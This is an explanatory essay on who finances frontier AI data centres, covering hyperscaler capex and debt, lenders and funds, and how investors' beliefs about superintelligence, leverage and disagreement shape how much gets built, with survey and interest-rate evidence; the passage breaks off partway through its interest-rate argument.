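# How the beliefs of capital providers shape the pace of frontier AI construction

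## Who pays for frontier AI data centres

Frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time, run in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on these chips and then run them for customers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a representative training campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. That campus draws 200 megawatts and uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. A one-gigawatt campus, five times the size, costs about $41 billion.

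The laboratories do not earn enough to pay such sums. Cloud companies, conglomerates, state investment funds, infrastructure funds, banks and bond buyers put up most of the money. All are capital providers, meaning they supply money for AI companies or their infrastructure, as owners or lenders. Some say publicly that they invest because they expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, or something similarly transformative. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank is the best-known of these conviction investors. Many other capital providers need no opinion about whether superintelligence is coming. A pension fund that buys an Amazon bond gets its interest as long as Amazon stays solvent, whatever AI can eventually do. To judge how far the expectation of superintelligence drives construction, and how much influence the financing gives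 to people who want AI developed safely, we first need to know who pays whom and on what terms.

### The chain of payment

According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits and possibly more than they could raise from investors on their own. Laboratories in this position mostly rent computing power under contracts with companies that run data centres, paying for the use of the chips as they go.

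That company is often a hyperscaler, one of the few firms that run the largest cloud data centres. The main American ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Alphabet and Meta also build for their own AI laboratories. A hyperscaler can build and own a data centre, or lease one from a developer, a firm that finds the site, secures the power and manages the construction. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) notes that the developer may have financed the property, the construction and the equipment separately, with loans from private-credit funds, insurers and pension funds.

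Leasing separates the company that uses the chips from the owners of the building. In Van Nieuwerburgh's account, the owners are developers, infrastructure funds, property companies and private equity firms, and the lenders are banks, private-credit funds and securitisation vehicles (which bundle loans and sell claims on the bundle). Lenders will finance a very expensive and specialised building if a company with a strong credit rating has promised to pay rent on it for many years. A young laboratory with large losses could not make that promise credibly, but it benefits from a hyperscaler's credit when it rents from one.

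The funds invest other people's savings. Insurers invest their customers' premiums, pension funds invest the contributions of future pensioners, and sovereign wealth funds invest a state's money. A nurse with a workplace pension and a life insurance policy may well own a small part of a data centre without knowing it.

Income flows back along the same route. Users pay the laboratory, the laboratory pays the hyperscaler, the hyperscaler pays rent to the developer, and the developer pays interest to its lenders and keeps the rest for its owners. If the laboratory stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes the rent. The developer's lenders therefore have much less reason than the laboratory's shareholders to ask how good the next model will be.

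### Owning and lending

Money enters this chain as equity or debt. Equity is an ownership share. Its value can rise without limit if the venture succeeds, but its holders are paid last if the venture fails. Debt is a loan at agreed interest. Lenders have a claim ahead of the owners, but they get back no more than their money and the interest, however valuable the borrower becomes.

Debt comes in several forms. A bond is a loan split into tradable pieces, which a company sells to many investors at once. Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk of default. Safer bonds are "investment grade", and riskier ones, which have to pay more interest, are "high yield". A bank loan comes from one bank or a group of banks, and developers commonly use one to fund construction. Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. The borrower negotiates directly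 with a few lenders, and outsiders may never see the terms.

Many newer deals also use a special-purpose vehicle, a company that a sponsor creates to own one project and borrow against it, so that the debt is not the sponsor's own. Its lenders rely for repayment on the project's income, usually rent, and on any promises a stronger company has added.

### How much the builders spend

The usual measure of construction is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The market research firm TrendForce produces one of the broader counts, covering five American cloud companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four Chinese ones (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent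 from 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. It has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 percent to 60 percent. S&P, the ratings and financial data company, forecasts $1.3 trillion in 2027 for six US companies. The two forecasts cover different companies, so the difference between their totals is weak evidence that the forecasters disagree.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts capital spending by the five American hyperscalers alone at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with a projected total above $800 billion for 2026. Chicago Booth puts 2025 spending by "the big hyperscalers" at about $380 billion and also expects it to roughly double. All of these totals include some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

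Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the whole American pipeline of data centres would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, whoever pays, if builders finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and have begun work on another 118. That would take an average of 3.6 percent of US GDP a year. Nobody has committed that money yet, and a good part of it would have to come from outside the hyperscalers.

### When the hyperscalers' own cash stopped being enough

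For years the hyperscalers could fund construction with cash from their existing businesses. Operating cash flow is the cash left from sales after running costs, and free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares.

The hyperscalers issued corporate bonds worth about $28 billion a year on average between 2020 and 2024, by Chicago Booth's count, then about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, described the change as a move "from cash flows to debt" in the subtitle of *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). By July, Reuters had reported in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra,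 2026) that the companies were starting to show returns on their AI investments while the cost of building reduced their free cash flow.

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' combined capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. EconoTimes reports a projected shortfall of $93.4 billion (*Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap*, 2026). A London equity research firm was slightly less pessimistic in September, forecasting that capex would take nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). Whether capex takes 95 or 110 percent of the cash, too little remains for dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions, so a company that wants to keep those up has to borrow.

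By the autumn of 2026, some companies were already spending more cash than their operations brought in. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, calculated that Amazon brought in $42.4 billion of operating cash in the quarter that ended in September and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a shortfall of roughly $35 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, forecasts in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) that the hyperscalers' free cash flow will fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Invesco's portfolios may hold these companies' bonds, so Brill has some interest in predicting a recovery.

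The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a similar squeeze over a longer period. According to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), large US data-centre builders' investment averaged $196.4 billion a quarter from late 2024 to mid-2026, against operating cash flow of $197.5 billion. Their net borrowing averaged about $30 billion a quarter, compared with about $3 billion in a comparison period before ChatGPT. The investment figures probably overstate the strain, because a companion piece from the same bank, summarised in EconoTimes' *US tech firms lift investment to 22% of assets* (2026), counts research spending as investment along with capex, and companies generally deduct research costs before calculating operating cash flow.

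Shareholders have also helped pay for construction by receiving a smaller share of the builders' operating cash flow. That share fell from 27.1 percent to 13.6 percent between the two periods, though payouts rose in dollars. Chipmakers, by contrast, took in $41 billion a quarter, invested $22.7 billion, and repaid slightly more debt than they issued. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing equipment, so much of the money that builders borrow ends up with chip suppliers, some of which have the cash to finance their own customers.

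The hyperscalers are not in financial distress. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but Brill notes that their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. In the St. Louis study, which also covers chipmakers, the companies' debt fell from nearly 30 percent of assets in 2023 to about 25 percent in early 2026. Columbia Business School, in an article on Van Nieuwerburgh's research, says that the biggest technology companies "can't — or don't want to" pay for everything themselves. The second explanation is plausible, because a company that could pay cash can still borrow to keep paying its dividend, or lease to keep a risky building off its books.

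Still, outside funding increases the number of people who have to agree to a project. When Amazon builds from its own cash, its managers have to believe in the project and its shareholders have to accept it. Lenders also have to agree if the next data centre depends on a bond sale or a developer's loan, and they have no share in the upside.

### How much they borrow

The *Financial Stability Report* published by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on 13 November 2026 has a section on borrowing for data centres, which the previous five editions did not. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6 percent of investment-grade bond issuance by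 nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

Investment-grade technology companies issued most of this debt, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, a summary of the Fed's report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Borrowing has been quick since then. Moltzen counts $50 billion and another 15 billion euros raised by four companies in the eight days from 29 October. Amazon and Alphabet have each raised about $35 billion this year in currencies other than the dollar, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) includes a separate analysis of big technology firms' growing presence in the euro bond market.

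Other totals for 2026 are lower, mostly because they count different things. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compares several. The Fed counts public bonds and "Rule 144A" securities, which large institutions buy privately and can trade among themselves, but not "Section 4(a)(2)" placements, which a borrower sells directly to a small number of buyers. The $599 billion is a market estimate that defines AI-related debt differently, so it is not simply part of the Fed's $680 billion. Investment-grade AI bonds alone total about $368 billion, and the bonds of the five American hyperscalers total between $228 billion and $296 billion. Brill's company-by-company list (Amazon $99 billion, Alphabet $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, Microsoft nothing) adds up to the bottom of that range, about a third of the Fed's total. Smaller technology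 companies, developers and project vehicles are also borrowing heavily.

The Fed's 2026 figure covers about ten months and its 2023 figure twelve, so the fivefold increase is, if anything, too low. Both figures count only new debt. The total outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing was more than $1.1 trillion in October, and private loans would add an amount the Fed finds hard to measure. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that the seven largest AI firms' debt for all purposes should pass $800 billion before the end of the year, although EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above that level by mid-year. Adding debt to capex would count the same dollars twice, because companies borrow in order to spend. All the debt totals leave out more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees.

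Lichtenberg, citing the Fed, reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-debt vehicles own the riskier portions of developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, a total that includes utilities and technology companies generally as well as data-centre projects.

### What each capital provider needs to happen

How a capital provider gets paid determines what it has to believe. A hyperscaler's bondholder needs the company to survive, and income from advertising and online shopping may be enough for that even if AI disappoints. The owner of a leased building needs the tenant to keep paying and the building to be worth something when the lease ends. A shareholder in a loss-making laboratory needs future profits many times larger than anything the laboratory earns now. Those profits could come from superintelligence, or from widely sold AI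 that falls well short of it.

| Capital provider | What it supplies | What it receives | Does its return depend on superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in AI laboratories, including conviction investors | Equity | A share of future profits, or a gain on selling the shares | More than anyone else's. A high enough purchase price may pay off only if AI becomes transformative |
| Hyperscalers | Cash from existing businesses, borrowed money, and their credit as tenants | Fees from laboratories and other cloud customers; chips for their own AI | No, but demand for computing has to last long enough to pay for the chips |
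| Sovereign wealth funds | Mainly equity, in laboratories or in data centres | Profits or rent, and sometimes computing capacity at home | Depends on the asset: more for a laboratory's shares than for a leased building |
| Infrastructure funds, property companies and private equity | Equity in buildings and power supply | Rent left over after interest, plus the resale value | Not directly. They need a solvent tenant and a useful building at the end of the lease |
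| Buyers of hyperscaler bonds, such as pension funds, insurers and mutual funds | Loans to the whole company | Fixed interest and repayment | No |
| Banks | Construction loans and credit lines | Interest and fees | No. They need the project finished and the loan repaid or refinanced |
| Private-credit funds and insurers | Negotiated loans to developers and special-purpose vehicles | Interest, often higher than on public bonds | No, but weak AI demand could hurt them where the tenant or guarantor is weak |
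| Chip suppliers | Equity in customers, and guarantees for their borrowing | Chip sales, and gains on the shares | Not strictly. They need customers to keep buying chips in large numbers |

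## How a belief about superintelligence changes what an investor will pay

The decision to build a data centre can be written as a bet with two outcomes. Let p be the probability an investor gives to superintelligence arriving in time for the data centre to profit from it. V(success) is what the data centre is worth to its owner if that happens, and V(ordinary) is what it is worth if AI remains a useful but normal technology. Both are in today's money. An investor who cares only about the average result builds if

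p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(ordinary) > cost

and the lowest probability at which building makes sense is

break-even p = (cost − V(ordinary)) / (V(success) − V(ordinary)).

### A $50 billion campus

In an invented example, a campus costs $50 billion and will be worth $300 billion with superintelligence or $35 billion without it, a loss of $15 billion. The break-even probability of superintelligence is 15/265, or about 5.7 percent, so an investor can think it quite unlikely and still build. If success were worth $3 trillion, the threshold would be about 0.5 percent. Most real investors would want better odds, because at these thresholds they would lose money more than 90 percent of the time.

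Now suppose the owner puts in $10 billion and borrows the other $40 billion. If superintelligence arrives, the owner repays the loan and, ignoring interest, keeps $260 billion. If it doesn't, the campus is worth less than the debt, so the owner hands it to the lender and loses only the $10 billion. The owner's break-even probability falls to 10/260, about 3.8 percent.

The campus is no better an investment than before. At a probability of 3.8 percent, its average value is about $45.2 billion, which is $4.8 billion less than it cost. The lender bears that loss, because about 96 times in 100 it recovers only $35 billion of its $40 billion loan. In *Managing the Leverage Cycle*, a talk given in Washington after the 2008 financial crisis, the Yale economist John Geanakoplos describes such a loan as giving the borrower a put option, which is the right to walk away and leave the lender with the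 asset.

The option exists only if the lender has no claim on the owner's other property. If the lender can pursue the owner for the missing $5 billion, the owner again risks $15 billion and the threshold goes back to 5.7 percent. A hyperscaler that sells ordinary bonds doesn't have the option, because it owes the money whatever happens to the campus. A special-purpose vehicle can usually walk away unless its sponsor has promised to cover the debt.

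A lender can also protect itself by demanding a higher repayment. Suppose it agrees with the owner about p, the probability of the good case, and wants to get $40 billion back on average. If p is 5.7 percent, it has to demand about $123 billion in the good case, at which point the deal is hardly a loan any more. The owner's threshold is then exactly 5.7 percent again. If p is 50 percent, the fair repayment is $45 billion, which looks like normal, if expensive, credit.

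So for an owner who could have paid the whole $50 billion in cash, borrowing adds construction only if lenders misjudge the risk or someone else, such as a guarantor, bears it. But an owner who has only $10 billion cannot build the campus without a loan. Whether that owner gets the loan depends on the lenders' beliefs, which may well differ from the owner's.

### When investors disagree

Informed people hold very different views about superintelligence, and the price of an AI asset need not match the average view. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that prices lean towards the optimists' view when pessimists cannot sell short. Short sellers borrow an asset, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. If that is impossible or expensive, sceptics can only stay away, so the remaining buyers are enthusiasts. Nobody can short a half-built data centre, and it is very hard to short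 shares in a laboratory that is not listed on a stock exchange.

Simsek (2021) builds Miller's argument into a small model in *The Macroeconomics of Financial Speculation*. Optimists expect an asset's earnings to grow faster than pessimists do, short selling is banned, and the optimists have enough money to buy everything on offer. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe investment returns 10 percent a year, optimists expect earnings to grow by 5 percent a year, and pessimists expect no growth. In the model, the asset is then worth 21 times current earnings to an optimist and 10 times to a pessimist. The market price is 21 times current earnings, the same as if there were no pessimists.

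The price can exceed what even optimists would pay to keep the asset. J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that investors will pay extra for the chance to resell to someone more optimistic. In Simsek's version, each new group of optimists expects only one year of fast growth and then turns pessimistic. With the same numbers, such an investor would pay 10.5 times earnings to hold the asset for good. The price is still 21 times earnings, because the investor plans to sell next year to a new optimist who will pay the same multiple. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong explained in 2003 why new optimists might keep appearing. Overconfident investors give their own information too much weight, so different people become the most hopeful as news arrives. Scheinkman and Xiong called the result a speculative bubble, meaning a price above what anyone would pay to keep the asset.

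AI valuations are hard to interpret. An investor who buys a laboratory's shares at a price that only superintelligence could justify may expect superintelligence, or may just expect another funding round at a higher price.

An old objection to this argument is that investors with wrong beliefs lose money until they no longer matter. Simsek answers that new investors, who may also be wrong, keep entering the market with fresh money. A more serious limit for AI is that optimists set the price only if they can afford the whole supply. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the American data-centre pipeline at $10.3 trillion, far more than the people who publicly expect superintelligence have. They need other people's money to set the price of data centres or decide how many get built.

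### How optimists borrow from sceptics

Geanakoplos ranks investors by how much they would pay for an asset. The most optimistic buy it, and the price settles at the valuation of the last buyer needed, whom he calls the marginal buyer. If a hundred investors have $1 billion each and cannot borrow, it takes the fifty most optimistic to buy a $50 billion campus. If each can borrow $4 for every dollar of their own, ten are enough. The marginal buyer is then the tenth most optimistic investor instead of the fiftieth, so the price rises even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

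*The Leverage Cycle* (Geanakoplos, 2009) argues that supply and demand determine how much people can borrow against an asset, as well as the interest rate they pay. Nervous lenders ask for more collateral. The paper's real-world example is the American mortgage securities that went bad in the financial crisis. In 2006 they were worth $2.5 trillion, and buyers needed only about $150 billion of their own cash to own all of them, because they could borrow about fifteen dollars for each dollar they put in. By the end of 2008 they could borrow only about 20 cents per dollar, and prices collapsed.

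In the model in Simsek (2013), *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints*, a sceptic's willingness to finance an enthusiast depends on what the two disagree about. Optimists have limited wealth and borrow from pessimists, with the asset itself as collateral. The pessimists value the collateral less, so they are reluctant to lend. They are much more reluctant if the disagreement is about how likely bad outcomes are, because those are the outcomes in which they lose money. If the two sides disagree only about how good the good outcomes will be, the disagreement matters little to the lender.

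To see the difference, suppose the campus in the example is worth $35 billion if demand is weak, $50 billion if demand is steady, and $300 billion if superintelligence arrives. Everyone puts the chance of weak demand at 20 percent. A lender who gives superintelligence no chance values the campus at $47 billion and would not build it. The same lender would still lend $40 billion against it for a promised repayment of $41.25 billion, because the expected repayment is $40 billion. An owner who shifts two percentage points of probability from steady demand to superintelligence, but otherwise agrees with the lender, expects to get back $12 billion on a $10 billion stake.

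With $50 billion in cash, this owner could build one campus without borrowing or five with loans. Borrowing adds construction here because the owner is short of cash, even though both sides consider the loan fairly priced. If the owner instead put the chance of weak demand at only 5 percent, the same loan would look overpriced, because the owner would expect to repay about $40.9 billion on average for the $40 billion borrowed. The owner would then want to borrow less.

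Lenders do little to restrain a belief in superintelligence, because it is mostly a belief about the very good outcomes. They do restrain optimism about ordinary demand for computing. A small amount of equity from investors who expect superintelligence can support a great deal of construction if lenders think ordinary demand will cover the debt, but much less if lenders start to doubt it, even when the investors' own convictions haven't changed.

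### Evidence that expectations move real investment

In these theories, beliefs change prices and how much people can borrow, but construction requires a further step. Simsek describes two ways an inflated share price can lead to new buildings. Managers who care about today's share price may build what shareholders want, whatever their own view. Managers who take a longer view may still build more, because selling overpriced shares is a cheap way to raise money. Managers can also build because they are optimistic themselves, and the evidence for this is stronger than for the other two routes.

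*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) uses a quarterly survey of American chief financial officers that Duke University runs with *CFO Magazine*. Since 1998, the officers have reported how much they expect their company's earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. The paper compares their earnings expectations with planned and actual investment, first across the economy over about 14 years and then for a smaller set of identifiable companies. When the officers as a group expected earnings growth to be one percentage point higher, they planned investment growth about 0.6 points higher. Within individual companies, the figure was 0.4 points. Actual investment growth over the following year was about 0.6 points higher in both sets of data.

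This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. A company that plans to build a factory might expect higher earnings because of it. Gennaioli and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much of the correlation, since new investment rarely pays off within a year and adds only a little to a company's existing capital. They also found that finance chiefs' optimism about the American economy as a whole was associated with higher investment, and one company's factory could hardly cause that optimism.

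Changes in the cost of money are harder to rule out. The link between expectations and plans is robust to controls for share prices, credit spreads, cash flow and uncertainty. The link with actual investment across the economy is less robust, falling from about 0.6 to 0.28 after accounting for share returns over the past year, and to 0.22 with a full set of controls. Share prices already reflect expectations, so the lower figures may understate the effect, but I would treat 0.6 as the top of the range.

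In the same survey, past profits help to predict finance chiefs' forecasting errors, which suggests that they expect recent results to continue. The survey's twelve-month horizon is also short for anyone interested in superintelligence. In *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues studied stock analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth at large American companies. When analysts were unusually optimistic, investment boomed in the near term, but one to two years later earnings growth disappointed and investment contracted.

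Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005) examine the route through share prices in *Do stock price bubbles influence corporate investment?* They start from Miller's argument and add that a company can sell overpriced shares by issuing new ones, which its sceptical investors cannot do. In their worked example, the share price is about 40 percent too high, and selling 14 percent of the company's equity lowers its yearly cost of capital from 20 percent to 14.2 percent. If it sells only half as many shares, the cost is 17 percent. Issuing more shares pushes the price down, so the company stops well before the overpricing disappears. A large bubble can therefore lead to rather little extra building.

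Gilchrist and colleagues tested this on 18,421 yearly observations of American companies from 1986 to 2000. They measured disagreement by the spread among analysts' earnings forecasts. When disagreement rose for reasons unrelated to a company's current profitability, the company issued more shares and invested more. The effect was small, with disagreement explaining 1.4 percent of the variation in investment within companies, against 48 percent for the profitability of capital. They note that analysts probably disagree less than investors do, and that their method leaves out any bubble that lifts all companies at once. An AI boom could be that kind of bubble, so the 1.4 percent figure is a poor guide to its effect on investment.

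Share prices probably matter more to companies that cannot pay for their plans themselves. In *Do Stock Prices Influence Corporate Decisions?*, Campello and Graham studied non-technology manufacturers during the 1990s technology bubble and concluded that high share prices affected companies by making it easier for them to raise money. A laboratory that depends on funding rounds is much more exposed to investors' beliefs than Microsoft.

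### What the GATE model implies about AI investment

If superintelligence is worth enough, it makes sense to spend an enormous amount on it. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI tried to estimate that amount using a model of the world economy, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE).

The model has three parts. In the first, spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the second, larger training runs let AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do for pay, and the remaining computing power runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. In the third, human and digital workers produce goods using ordinary capital, and part of the output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption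 over time.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion under its model's default settings. That is about 24 percent of world output, and about 26 times what TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend in 2026. Potlogea and Ho explain the figure mainly by the value of human work. The world pays workers roughly $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all of their tasks would capture much of that. An investment of $25 trillion equals half a year's wages, which a planner would gladly pay to bring full automation forward by several years.

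The best initial investment stays large even when the planner doubts how far automation can go. Epoch AI's model has an optional setting for this doubt. Potlogea and Ho gave a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks, and also assumed that developers see only a tenth of the effect of their research spending. Together, these assumptions lowered the best initial investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. As with the campus rule, when success is worth vastly more than the cost, halving its probability leaves most of the reason to spend.

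In the uncertainty setting, the planner considers several possible paths for automation, which look identical at first and then level off at different points. But in every run, the true path is the one that reaches full automation. A doubtful planner can therefore turn out too cautious but never too bold, and the model cannot show what happens if the world spends a quarter of its income on automation that never arrives.

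Another problem is that the planner counts benefits to everybody, while an investor counts only what the investor can keep. If competing laboratories drive down the price of AI work towards its cost, customers receive most of the $50 trillion and shareholders receive little of it. *GATE* leaves out competition between AI companies, prices and interest rates, so it also doesn't model the need to persuade lenders. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits. They also accept that the case for more investment has to be weighed against the harm AI development may do to others.

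The model's growth figures have attracted the most disbelief. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. The hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* described themselves as "practically falling out of our chairs" at that number. Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI presents all of the model's results as conditional on its assumptions, not as forecasts. Sceptics point out that the model has no explicit delay while businesses adopt AI and no separate treatment of the robots that manual work would require. Some AI researchers instead think the model is too conservative, because it does not allow AI to improve its own software very quickly without a matching expansion of the economy.

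Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI, though they admit they cannot fully explain the gap between the model and actual spending. The gap is so large that it is at least as good a reason to doubt the model as to doubt investors. Their analysis still supports the narrower point that someone who expects full automation, and expects to own a good part of the proceeds, can justify almost any physically possible amount of construction.

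### Other reasons to build the same campus

Most companies that build data centres have reasons unrelated to superintelligence, the most obvious being ordinary demand. In the two-outcome example, if the campus is worth $40 billion in the ordinary case instead of $35 billion, the break-even probability falls from 5.7 percent to 3.8 percent. Adding the same $5 billion to the value of success instead lowers it only to about 5.6 percent. Once the ordinary value passes $50 billion, even an investor who is certain that superintelligence will never come would build.

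This fits the hyperscalers fairly well, since their earnings have risen along with their debt, though not all of the increase comes from AI. It fits less well where a company builds far ahead of its sales. Even there, the company may expect rapid growth in ordinary business use, which is optimistic but doesn't require a belief in superintelligence.

Fear of a competitor also changes the calculation. Under the rule so far, a company that does not build loses nothing. Suppose instead that it would lose $15 billion of existing business because customers would move to a rival with more computing power. Building also loses $15 billion in the ordinary case, so any chance of superintelligence, however small, makes building the better choice. Several companies can reason this way at once and together build more than any of them wanted.

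One sign of such a race would be companies raising or cutting their budgets after a rival does. A company that acts on its own conviction should respond less to a rival's budget. But the two motives can be hard to separate. Some executives may fear a rival because they think the first company to reach superintelligence will take most of the market.

A fund manager who charges 1.5 percent a year on the $10 billion of equity in the campus collects $150 million a year whether or not superintelligence arrives, which is a good reason to raise a large fund and spend it. Fees do not explain why clients invest, and they explain very little of what Amazon or Alphabet spends, since nobody pays those companies a percentage of what they spend.

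Herding is more plausible across the whole market. A fund manager whose clients compare returns every quarter can lose clients by avoiding AI too early, even if avoiding it turns out to be right. Simsek cites evidence that hedge funds added to the overpricing of American internet shares in the late 1990s, and theories in which professionals knowingly "ride the bubble" because none of them can tell when the others will sell. Herding can make a boom much larger than investors' beliefs would support, but someone still has to start the boom, and a small group of investors who sincerely expect superintelligence could be enough to do so.

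A decision to build therefore reveals little about p. Buying shares in a laboratory at a very high price reveals more, if the buyer uses their own money, has no existing business to defend, and does not plan to sell early.

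## What surveys and market prices show about investors' beliefs

A few investors say openly what they expect. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank cites superintelligence as his reason for investing, while sovereign wealth funds also cite financial returns and national strategy. Such statements come from a small group, and anyone raising money for AI has a reason to sound confident. To learn what capital providers as a group believe, we need surveys and market prices.

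Counting how often people use the word "superintelligence" would not help much in measuring investors' beliefs, because American officials who use the word may just mean AI. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 partly attributes high share prices to enthusiasm for "super intelligence". A Chinese news agency's account, 财联社's *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026), notes that this is President Trump's preferred name for AI. 樊 summarised the same passage using the term "artificial intelligence".

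### Fund managers on AI spending

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers covered 169 investors with $461 billion under management in November 2026. A record 38 percent thought companies were investing too much, according to *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026). Bloomberg's report in the newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026) dates the survey to 6–12 November and calls the 38 percent a net figure, which normally means the share answering "too much" minus the share answering "too little". That report's headline applies the figure to AI spending, but the question was about companies' investment in general.

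In Bank of America's survey, some 52 percent of respondents expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. An AI bubble ranked first as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do a lot of damage, with 34 percent choosing it, up from 23 percent in October, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). A hyperscaler running into trouble with its debt came second. Hyperscaler bonds were the most likely source of a credit crisis for 38 percent of respondents, and private credit for 30 percent, as HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports. Only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

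None of these questions was about how capable AI will become. A manager who expects superintelligence in 2030 might still think companies are overinvesting, because competition could pass most of the gains to customers or the debts could come due too early. Another manager might see AI as a modest office tool and consider current spending reasonable.

The answers also change too quickly to reflect settled views about the technology. In October, the share of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points. In November the gap fell to 12 points, the largest monthly fall since June 2006. Technology stocks had just dropped because of worries that data-centre spending would slow after the US midterm elections. The managers still leaned towards technology, and only 3 percent predicted a recession.

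### The Federal Reserve's survey of market contacts

Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly ask market professionals about risks to US financial stability. In autumn 2026, 87 percent named AI, up from 50 percent in spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The spring survey had only 20 respondents, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, so 50 percent was ten people. The previous autumn's survey had 23. If the latest survey was about as large, 87 percent would be 17 to 20 people.

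According to 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, respondents who named AI as a risk worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing, and a market-wide fall in prices if AI companies' profits grew more slowly. The first worry suggests that AI will be very capable and the last that it will disappoint investors, but both count towards the 87 percent. The increase since spring shows that more of these professionals worry about AI, but not whether more of them expect superintelligence.

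Respondents could name several risks. A general fall in risky assets came second, named by 52 percent, followed by higher long-term interest rates (48 percent), and cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt (43 percent each). The staff collected the answers in September and October, before the November market falls.

### The interest-rate argument

Market prices have an advantage over surveys because investors lose money when they are wrong. Government bonds are especially useful because their payments don't depend on the profits of any AI company. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prices of these bonds should still reflect whether investors expect transformative AI. This category is broader than superintelligence and includes any AI that could dramatically speed up economic growth or threaten human survival.

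One argument links investors' beliefs about AI to the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. They would rather spend more now, and some will borrow to do it. With fewer people lending and more borrowing, the real rate has to rise until lending is attractive again. Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people who don't expect to be alive later have no use for savings. Long-term real rates should therefore be high whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly.

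Economists often write the relationship roughly as

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth − effect of uncertainty

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, one more percentage point of expected yearly growth raises the real rate by two points. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be.

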